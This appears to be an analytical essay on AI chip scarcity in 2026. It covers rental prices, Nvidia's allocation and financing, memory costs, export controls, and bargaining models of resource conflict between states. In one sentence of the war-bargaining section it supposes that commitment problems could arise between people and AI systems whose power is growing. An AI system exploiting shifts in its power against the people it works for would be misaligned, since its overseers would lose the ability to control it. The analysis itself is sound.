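Much of the news about a chip glut in late November comes from two sources. One is The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, which described a sudden excess of supply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays its details. Server suppliers were offering discounts and faster delivery to clear their stock. An unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for others said rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who heads the start-up Featherless AI, had just agreed leases of three to five years at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

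These accounts come from a few traders in a market where most contracts are private. They are consistent with each other, but a trading event may attract sellers because buyers with large budgets negotiate elsewhere.

The other source is a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients on 24 or 25 November (accounts differ). According to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, the note reported that SpaceX, the Musk company that leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic, had cut its asking price for Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Headlines described this as a cut of "up to 35 per cent". It applied only to small clusters on short terms and brought their price to roughly what SpaceX's largest customers already paid. New Street Research therefore saw no collapse in prices, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*. SpaceX could no longer charge small customers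 the premium they had been paying for scarce chips.

SemiAnalysis also wrote that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips. Some retellings reported this as fact, but neither company has confirmed it. SpaceX was already offering the chips to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, roughly 23 per cent below the market rate.

According to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商*, Musk replied that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising for the large, complete clusters that developers use to train models. He has billions of dollars in rent at stake, but such a split is plausible because a developer can't easily combine many small clusters in different buildings into one large one for training.

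Prices in completed deals are better evidence than asking prices, and they fell less than the headline figure. In Ornn's index, rents had dropped by about 9 per cent for the B200 and 16 per cent for the H200 since early November, and by 24 per cent for the newer B300 since mid-October. The B200's rent was still about 50 per cent higher than in late August.

Supply and demand had both shifted. New American export rules pushed chips meant for Chinese customers of South-East Asian data centres onto the market elsewhere, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). Owners also expected many more chips, which gave SpaceX a reason to find tenants early. JPMorgan had estimated in June that shipments would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

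The change came quickly. Earlier in November, start-ups that resell rented capacity were still finding it harder to get enough, and some had begun buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*.

In early December, brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers they didn't need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Yet three providers of rental indices, Ornn, SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data, found prices relatively stable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. The 世界新聞網 article suggests that the wrong companies may have been holding the chips, rather than that too few people wanted them. However, most of the data come from neoclouds, and the largest cloud companies account for much more of the demand.

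The shortage in small, short-term rentals had ended by late November, and some server sellers faced a glut at their asking prices. The evidence for a glut across the whole market is weak.

### Why chips can be short and unsold at once

Chip and memory makers reported no glut. Nvidia's revenue rose from $96.2 billion in its second quarter to $107.6 billion in its third. Customers had already contracted for more than 75 per cent of what the memory maker Micron would deliver in its 2027 financial year, and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said demand was still growing faster than supply, according to Fakti.bg.

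Chip sales and memory contracts reflect earlier decisions than short-term rents do. Nvidia books revenue when it sells a chip, often months before anyone uses it, and its customers decided to buy even earlier. Memory contracts for 2027 reflect what buyers expected to need when they signed. Rents for a few days or weeks respond to current demand, so they can start to fall in the same month that sales reach a record.

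A chip also earns nothing until its owner has electricity, a building with cooling, money for the equipment and paying users. As with the inputs to the chip, the scarcest of these sets the limit. If a company receives 10,000 chips but has power for 6,000, it has 4,000 to sell or store. Another company with spare power may be short of those chips. The surplus and the shortage can last until someone moves the chips, which takes time when they are already in racks.

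Credit seems to have been the tightest of these inputs for many neoclouds in late 2026. According to Waters, lenders who had advanced 80 per cent of a chip's value in the summer now wanted to lend only 50 to 60 per cent. A buyer of $100 million worth of chips would then need $40 million to $50 million in cash instead of $20 million. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter and lost $709 million. A company in that position may have to turn down chips that its customers would use.

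Nvidia offered its more creditworthy buyers between 90 days and a year to pay. Some of its record revenue was therefore money it had not yet collected, which makes the figure a less certain sign of demand.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave another reason for caution at an event held by the news outlet Semafor on 16 November (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). He warned that several chipmakers were planning around the same few buyers. When there was essentially one supplier, he explained, it could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need and plan its production accordingly. Now, he said, each supplier assumes that OpenAI will buy all its chips (格隆汇, 2026, *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求*).

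TSMC tries to avoid this double counting by making its own estimate of demand. Counting the same buyer twice makes a shortage look worse than it is, because the buyer will cancel some orders as soon as one supplier delivers. Altman still thought that supply was behind demand in the short term. As a large buyer, he gains if suppliers compete for his orders, but the overlap he described does not depend on his motives.

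### Why efficiency may not end scarcity

Better software and chips let a developer produce more tokens, the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, from each chip-hour. This may not reduce the number of chips people need. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines came to need less of it for each task.

Whether more efficient use of chips raises or lowers demand for them depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2 to the power *e*. Suppose a developer's customers use the output of 100 chip-hours a day. The developer then doubles the tokens it gets from each chip-hour and halves the price, passing on the whole saving.

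| Elasticity | Tokens used | Chip-hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 71 |
| 1 | Twice as many | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 141 |

If the elasticity is above one, customers more than double their use and the developer needs more chips than before, but if it is below one, the developer needs fewer. Customers' total spending changes in the same proportion as the chip-hours, so spending figures give a rough idea of the elasticity.

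Figures from June 2026 fit Jevons's argument but don't confirm it. The price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But the two changes cover different periods, and models had improved greatly in the meantime, which could have raised spending even if prices had not fallen.

By autumn, spending on tokens had almost stopped growing. Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, had found a 41 per cent drop since March in the effective price its customers paid for tokens. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), their spending grew by only 1.5 per cent across August and September and another 1.65 per cent in October, while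 the number of tokens kept rising. Nearly flat spending at falling prices suggests an elasticity of about one. However, Ramp's customers are a small part of the market, and spending had jumped by 42 per cent in July, so a few months of slow growth may mean little.

Employees apparently still start most of the AI work at businesses, although agents that work around the clock were expected to push up demand. Ramp's economists looked for these agents in the weekly pattern of use, since agents can run on Sundays as easily as on weekdays. Sunday's share of business tokens fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. A provider can therefore be short of chips on a Tuesday afternoon and have idle ones on Sunday.

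Tokens can be cheap while chips are expensive. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that H100 rents rose over 2026 while token prices fell. Greater efficiency makes an hour on a chip more productive, which can make that hour worth more. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also in a price war, so some of the fall in token prices probably came from cuts to their margins.

Even a low elasticity wouldn't end scarcity. If developers need 71 chip-hours instead of 100, rents fall until someone finds a use for the other 29. Those uses may be worth less, but they still displace one another.

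### What a glut would change

AI chips remained scarce when rents fell in November. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, still rented for $1.04 an hour in Ornn's index, while the electricity to run it costs about 10 cents an hour at most, assuming it draws up to one kilowatt and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Users were still outbidding one another for the chip, so the premise that one party's use of compute leaves less for others still held.

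A glut would make conflict over chips less likely. The cheaper chip-hours are, the less anyone gains by stealing them or fighting over them instead of paying for them. Companies with spare capacity also look for customers, and a buyer turned away by one seller can go to another. But a glut helps only those who are allowed to buy. A government that bars a rival from the market can keep compute scarce for that rival even while sellers elsewhere have chips they can't rent out.

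A glut might not last either. Low rents discourage companies from ordering chips and building fabs, and when demand returns, a new fab takes years to start producing. In mid-November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators by 28 per cent for 2028 and by about 40 per cent for 2029 and 2030. It still expected $923 billion in 2030, more than double its estimate for 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*.

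Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems with roughly human-level power. Chip rents in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how much compute people and such systems would want. If an hour on a chip could do an hour of skilled work, employers could use far more chips than they do today, and a surplus by the standards of 2026 could disappear quickly.

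## Who gets the chips

A seller that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose among them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in April 2026 that the company allocates chips first come, first served and does not favour the highest bidder, Liang reports in *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*. According to a copy of the report on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether their data centres are ready, and then fills orders by date. A customer with an unfinished building may have to wait. Huang also said that quoted prices don't rise with demand.

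An auction might earn Nvidia more in the short run, but the company could lose its customers' trust. Fortune (2024) pointed out that buyers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or turn to a rival such as AMD. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips, two customers each need 100,000, and it divides the chips in proportion to orders. If both customers order what they need, each gets 50,000. If one orders 200,000 instead, it gets about 67,000. If both order 200,000, each gets 50,000 again, but Nvidia has orders for 400,000 chips when its customers need only 200,000.

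Chinese companies may have padded their orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a chip that American rules allow Nvidia to sell them. They ordered about 6 million but expected to receive only tens of thousands, or around 1 per cent, within four months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Nvidia could reportedly make 3 million in 2027.

Other reports suggest that Nvidia doesn't allocate chips by order date alone. SemiAnalysis believes that Nvidia informally gives preferential access to its GPUs to the SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes HBM. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that in November Nvidia began asking neoclouds for a list of their customers and each customer's needs before allocating any chips. Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre falls behind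 schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published these rules.

Companies ration chips internally too. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called dividing up the company's GPUs "pain and suffering", and that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, finds GPUs scarce even at Nvidia.

### Contracts, prepayment and credit

Nvidia signs contracts with suppliers years in advance so that it has chips to allocate. In late October 2026, it had commitments to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

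Buying on this scale also gets Nvidia a discount. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027, and other large customers $3.70 to $4.10. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, so Nvidia would save roughly $1,600 to $1,800 per GPU.

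A buyer can prepay, which gives the supplier money to build a production line and the buyer a claim on its output. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has said the company may prepay its suppliers. Sellers can also ask for more money upfront from customers they regard as risky. In one proposal, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot would have paid 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

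Nvidia also helps data centre builders borrow, so that they can buy its chips. If a lender doubts that a new data centre will find paying tenants, Nvidia can promise to cover some of the payments if the tenant defaults. The largest such guarantee supports nine buildings in Ohio, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years and which will, with some exceptions, contain only Nvidia equipment. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), Nvidia's exposure will rise to a maximum of $105 billion as the buildings open, then shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The first guarantee takes effect in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and the company has so far paid nothing under any of its guarantees.

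Some smaller buyers can't afford Nvidia's equipment without its backing, so Nvidia's opinion of them affects both whether they get chips and whether they get a loan. Its largest customers depend on it less. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) notes that Google and Microsoft have designed their own AI chips.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned the most. People in the industry call these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres.

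The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts them by who uses them, and gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
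|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly two-fifths to half of the 12 million to 16 million then running. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

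Nvidia's sales have become less concentrated. According to figures in Libnanews' *Nvidia*, hyperscalers bought 69 per cent of its data-centre products in the quarter ending October 2025 and 56 per cent a year later. Their share of all compute may not have fallen, because Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He reasons that the two companies will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But half of the new chips and less than half of the old ones can't add up to a majority, so the two companies would have to take well over half of the capacity that suppliers add in 2028 for the forecast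 to come true.

### Dearer memory, phones and computers

The AI boom makes memory more expensive even for people who never rent an AI chip. When AI companies order more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory makers produce it on wafers they would have used for ordinary DRAM, giving up about three bits of DRAM for each bit of HBM. AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM, so phone and computer makers compete for what remains.

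DRAM prices reportedly rose 172 per cent during 2025. In late 2025 shops in Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, limited how much memory each customer could buy, and some kits had more than doubled in price. TrendForce forecast in August 2026 that contract prices for server DRAM would rise about 270 per cent that year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts*.

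In early 2026 the computer maker HP told investors that memory accounted for 35 per cent of the cost of a PC's materials, up from 15 to 18 per cent a quarter earlier. If the cost of the other parts stayed the same, the total cost of materials rose by 26 to 31 per cent. A manufacturer can respond by raising its prices, fitting less memory or accepting a smaller profit. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145 in December 2025. That month Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, predicted that the average phone would cost 6.9 per cent more in 2026.

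Higher memory prices can take time to affect console buyers. Sony cut the price of its PlayStation 5 by $100 for Black Friday 2025, when memory prices were already rising. Valve, by contrast, delayed its new Steam Machine, which it had planned to release in early 2026.

Contracts protect some buyers. Apple had secured its DRAM through the first quarter of 2026, while suppliers wanted smaller electronics firms to pay in advance. Cheap devices are the most exposed because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. The research firm Gartner expects laptops under $500 to become unprofitable to make within two years.

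### When a signed price does not hold

Even buyers of AI servers with signed contracts have had to pay more. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro asked customers for 25 to 45 per cent more on some orders, months after signing, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. The figures come from unnamed sources. The customers included the trading firms Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading. Most customers seem to have paid, and one person said they did so because the compute was valuable to them.

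A rise in memory prices increases a server's cost more when memory makes up a larger share of that cost. Memory and storage account for around half the cost of the parts in an ordinary server. If memory alone were half the cost of an ordinary server and a tenth of the cost of an AI server, tripling its price would double the cost of the ordinary server but add only 20 per cent to the cost of the AI server.

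XTX, a trading firm, took Dell's Irish company to the High Court in Dublin in June 2026 over a price increase on servers, according to The Irish Times' *Dell sued by Finnish company over $70m price increase* (2026). XTX says it agreed in November 2025 to buy 1,680 servers from Dell for a Finnish data centre at a fixed price of about $549 million, and also paid $5 million to protect itself against later increases. Delivery slipped by two months, and Dell asked for another $62 million to $70 million because components had become more expensive.

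Dell disputes XTX's claims. It said it was unwilling to lose tens of millions of dollars on the deal, and that other customers had tried rival suppliers, then returned and accepted the price increases. Dell has agreed to deliver the servers, and a third party is holding about $70 million in escrow until the dispute is over. The judge admitted the case to the fast-track Commercial Court and adjourned it to December.

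TechRadar infers from Dell's accounts that the company is largely passing its costs on to customers. Dell's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sells, rose only from 21.1 to 21.2 per cent. But when costs rise, keeping the same margin means making more profit on each server. Suppose a server sells for $100,000 and its parts cost $78,800. If the parts become $20,000 more expensive and Dell raises the price by the same amount, its margin falls to 17.7 per cent. To keep the margin at 21.2 per cent, Dell has to raise the price by about $25,400. Dell sells many products, so its overall margin doesn't prove that it did this on AI servers.

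Nvidia, by contrast, absorbed higher costs on orders it had already accepted and expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent as a result. It could afford this more easily than Dell, because a cost increase worth a tenth of the sale price would take about 13 per cent of Nvidia's gross profit but 47 per cent of Dell's. Nvidia told some of its largest customers to expect prices more than 15 per cent higher for servers shipping from early 2027.

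### University researchers

Universities have less money than trading firms, and their orders are too small to matter to suppliers. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers for *$100K or 100 Days*, published in late 2024, before the worst of the shortage. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100s. The sample was small, and researchers short of chips may have been more likely to respond.

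Having fewer chips often means waiting longer. The same researchers found that, with careful tuning, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs and taken three days. An 18-day wait is tolerable for a single model but not for a study that needs fifty, and for the largest models the wait would be years.

Governments give researchers some access to computing power. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot of a national AI research resource had given more than 400 research teams access to computers, data and models by August 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. OpenAI was using roughly 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The British government plans to expand its public AI research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. However,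 if the amount of compute that suppliers add each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would be nearly a hundred times larger after five years, so public researchers' share would shrink even though they had more chips.

### Do high prices pay for themselves?

Some economists would reply that high prices end a shortage by giving suppliers both the money and a reason to expand. Nvidia is spending billions of dollars on additional packaging, testing and other capacity that becomes available in 2027 and 2028 (Uko 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). If governments had capped prices in 2026, suppliers would have had less reason to build, and the shortage might have lasted longer.

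That is a good argument against price caps, but the people hurt by the shortage now are often not the ones who will benefit later. Someone who bought a laptop in 2026 paid more because of the memory shortage, and will benefit from a new factory in 2028 only by buying another laptop. A researcher who gave up a project won't get the lost years back. Much of the new capacity is also already reserved. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the boards that chips sit on, plans to raise the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*.

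Consumers might still gain if chipmakers overbuild, since memory has become very cheap in past gluts. But a collapse of the AI boom could also help the largest companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares the boom to the building of the railways and warns that dominant firms could absorb failed rivals unless regulators act first. Cheap chips would then go to buyers who still had money.

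### Opposition to data centres

Some people who don't want chips at all oppose the build-out because of the noise from data centres near their homes, the land and water these use, and the risk of higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these projects were delayed rather than blocked, and a developer may build elsewhere. But Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites are ready, so when a town council refuses a permit, a cloud company can lose its place in the queue for chips.

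### Competition or conflict?

Dell's demand for more money resembles what economists call hold-up, in which one side waits until the other has committed itself and then asks for better terms. Even if the court finds that Dell broke its contract, the demand isn't conflict in the strict sense, which requires force, theft or sabotage. A customer with an empty data centre loses money every day and will pay a good deal to avoid starting again with another supplier. XTX could go to court instead, and both companies agreed to put the case on the fast track, but a breach of contract is more dangerous when no court can enforce a ruling.

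Hoarding is harder to classify because it can deny chips to a rival without force. Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's purchases as effectively keeping competitors from getting enough production capacity. One test is whether a purchase would still make sense if it didn't harm rivals. Nvidia's purchases largely pass, since Kress says demand exceeds what the company can supply. Huang reportedly worried in August that Nvidia had committed to buy too much. A company that bought HBM only to leave it in a warehouse would fail the test and might break competition law. Even so, it would have paid for the HBM, and a regulator could order it to stop.

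Stealing chips is a conflict with their owner, who loses them and receives nothing. Smuggling is also illegal, but the smuggler usually buys the chips from a willing seller. In 2026, prosecutors charged several senior Super Micro employees with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). They are accused of defying the American government, which, unlike a chip company, can enforce its restrictions with arrests and prison sentences.

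## When scarcity leads to conflict, and the rivalry between states over chips

A court can order Dell to deliver servers if it breaks a contract, but no court has similar power over a government that seizes a rival's chips or bombs its factories. States still settle most of their disputes over resources without fighting.

### Why scarcity alone does not explain war

Because wars destroy lives and wealth, both sides would gain by settling in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war and builds a simple model of it.

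Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a stock of chips worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, war is worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). A is therefore better off with any peaceful split that gives it more than 50, and B with any that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and political scientists call this interval the bargaining range.

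If A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides the fractions cA and cB of the stock's value, both sides prefer a settlement to war when A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so the range exists as long as fighting costs something. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the stock in any proportion and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling. If leaders dislike risk, the range is wider, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war.

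In the model, scarcity raises the value of the stock. Suppose chips become so scarce that the same stock is worth 200, while a war still costs each side 10. War is now worth 110 to A and 70 to B, so both prefer a split that gives A between 110 and 130, or 55 to 65 per cent of the stock, compared with 50 to 70 per cent before. Negotiators have less room for error and each percentage point is worth more, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to war.

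A state may also start with less than it could expect to win by fighting. If A holds 30 of the original 100 and war is worth 50 to it, A has a reason to attack. B can remove that reason by handing over slightly more than 20. B then keeps almost 50, whereas war would bring it only 30.

### How bargaining fails

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.75 chance of winning, while B thinks its own chance is 0.5. A then won't accept less than 65 and B won't accept less than 40, which adds up to 105 when there is only 100 to share. The bargaining range disappears whenever the two sides' combined overconfidence (here 0.25) exceeds the combined cost of war (0.2).

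Rival states could avoid conflict over chips by telling each other what they know. But a state that exaggerates its strength may get a better deal, so its rival has little reason to believe its claims. Proving a claim can also mean losing the advantage. A government that has found a way into a rival's data centres can't prove it without revealing the vulnerability, which the rival could then fix.

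The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides like a deal today but one will later have a reason to break it. If B is about to become much stronger, it can promise to treat A generously, but nothing will hold it to that promise. A may prefer to fight while it can still win. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of commitment problem, including disputes over things that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Compute would be another example if AI became important enough in war, since a state that gave up some of its chips in a settlement might later be too weak to defend the rest. Similar problems could arise between people and AI systems whose power is growing.

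Fearon is less convinced that wars happen because the stakes can't be divided. Some stakes are hard to split, such as the Spanish throne that two candidates sought in 1870, but states can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Sicilian Mafia families used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that even when stakes are indivisible, there are bargains that both sides prefer to war. Chip-hours are easy to divide, but a decisive lead in AI, if one is possible, would be much harder to share.

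### Wars over resources that run out

Fearon's model describes a single dispute, while *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) models what happens over time as a resource runs out. One country owns a fixed stock of the resource and another wants it. Each year the second country can either trade for the resource or arm itself and invade. If it invades, it captures part of what is left, and the war destroys the rest.

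The elasticity of demand determines whether the buyer becomes more eager to fight. The table shows what happens when the amount available in a year halves, assuming a constant elasticity.

| Elasticity | Price | Value of the year's supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |

When the elasticity of demand is below one, the price rises faster than the quantity falls, so the shrinking stock is worth more and the buyer arms itself more heavily. Oil is a likely example. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates that its elasticity is 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run and less than one in the long run. When the elasticity is above one, people find substitutes, and there is less reason to fight over the remaining stock.

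Competition among sellers can make war start sooner when demand is inelastic. A small mining company ignores how its own sales affect the risk of invasion. If it expects to lose its deposit in a war, it sells as much as it can beforehand, which makes the resource scarcer and the war more likely. In the extreme case, where companies can extract as fast as they like and the buyer is strong enough, war breaks out at once.

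The owner's government can sometimes prevent war by slowing extraction and offering the buyer terms at least as good as the buyer could get by fighting. But the buyer can't trust those terms to last, so it has to stay armed to keep them. The owner in effect pays for these weapons by offering better terms. If the weapons cost enough, the arrangement can cause a war that would not have happened under free trade.

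Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over nitrate and guano deposits. Farmers in Britain were unwilling to switch to other fertilisers even when prices rose. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the proceeds from guano equally, and in 1872 to regulate the industry together, but the arrangement failed. Chile won the war, and its national revenue rose from 15 million to 60 million pesos between 1880 and 1890. The case fits the theory well, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often scarce resources cause wars.

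The model also covers several buyers competing for the same resource. In one simple version, if the stock per buyer stays the same, each buyer's spending on arms is proportional to (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of buyers. Going from two buyers to ten would therefore raise each one's spending by 80 per cent.

### How chips differ from oil and nitrates

Chips don't run out the way oil does. Factories add so many each year that data centres captured from a neighbour would soon hold a much smaller share of the world's compute. The nearest equivalent to an oil field is a chip factory, and TSMC is building more of them. It is also unclear whether demand is inelastic. Business spending in late 2026 pointed to an elasticity of about one for AI output, which would leave the incentive to fight roughly unchanged.

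A fab is also very hard to capture in working order. Fighting could ruin its cleanrooms and machines, and even an undamaged fab needs spare parts, chemicals, chip designs and experienced engineers. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for destruction, but war would probably destroy far more of a fab than of a nitrate deposit.

If war would destroy most of the disputed stock, almost any peaceful division is better for both sides than fighting. Suppose that a war over A and B's stock of 100 would leave only 20 usable, and that each side would also lose the equivalent of 10 by fighting. A's 60 per cent chance of winning is then worth 12, or 2 after subtracting that loss. B's 40 per cent chance is worth 8, or minus 2. A would accept any share above 2, and B would be better off giving up everything than going to war.

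The result changes if each state cares only about its lead, meaning its own chips minus its rival's. War then gives A an expected lead of 4 (12 minus 8), or minus 6 after the cost of fighting. A prefers a peaceful split only if it gets more than 47, since 47 minus 53 is also minus 6. By the same reasoning, B won't accept a split that gives A more than 57. The bargaining range shrinks to 10, half its original size, because each side now gains when the other loses its chips.

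A state therefore has little to gain by capturing chip factories, but it may have a reason to keep a rival from using them. The resource-war model leaves out this motive because the buyer in the model cares only about its own consumption. How much governments care about their lead depends on what they expect from AI. If AI mainly makes economies more productive, a rival's data centre does them little harm, but if it can decide wars, they may see every chip the rival gets as a threat.

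### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, deliberately creating scarcity to try to protect its lead in AI without force. It has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of the restrictions because it also has other causes, including how much American companies spend.

Embargoes are much older than chips. In the eighth century BC, the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser III controlled Phoenicia and banned exports of its timber to Egypt, which needed tall cedars for temples and funerals. The Egyptians responded by supporting rebellions against the Assyrians in Palestine, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to get the embargo lifted.

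China has had less violent ways to get chips. It can buy the weaker ones that American rules permit, rent restricted ones abroad, smuggle them or make its own.

Permission to buy a chip doesn't guarantee supply, as the long queue for Nvidia's permitted RTX Pro 5500 shows. If all the controls were lifted tomorrow, Chinese companies would have to queue with everyone else, and most of the chips they bought would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

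Renting chips is harder to control than shipping them, because a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. By November 2026, American licensing rules had begun to close this route by holding back chips meant for Chinese customers of data centres in South-East Asia. Nvidia had tightened its own rules on such rentals, reportedly with a 49 per cent cap on Chinese customers. To enforce rental rules, officials have to find out who is behind a customer's account, which may belong to a shell company in a third country.

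Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China, but nobody knows how many. The largest recent case concerns about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. At the H100's release price of $34,000, that sum would buy about 74,000 chips, equal to nearly 4 per cent of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China. The real number is probably smaller, because servers contain other expensive parts and newer chips cost more, though newer chips are also more powerful. The case also covers only the smuggling that prosecutors say they found.

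In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, using firmware features that reveal each chip's location. They mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Location checks would help expose smuggling but wouldn't reveal who was using a chip over the internet.

China has no foundry comparable to TSMC. SMIC, its most advanced foundry, has made AI processors for Huawei with older lithography machines because Dutch export rules prevent ASML from selling it EUV machines. The older machines need several exposures to print each of a chip's finest layers, which takes longer and ruins more chips. If Chinese fabs and memory makers overcame these problems, China's demand for foreign chips would become more elastic, and under the resource-war model it would have less reason to fight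 for them.

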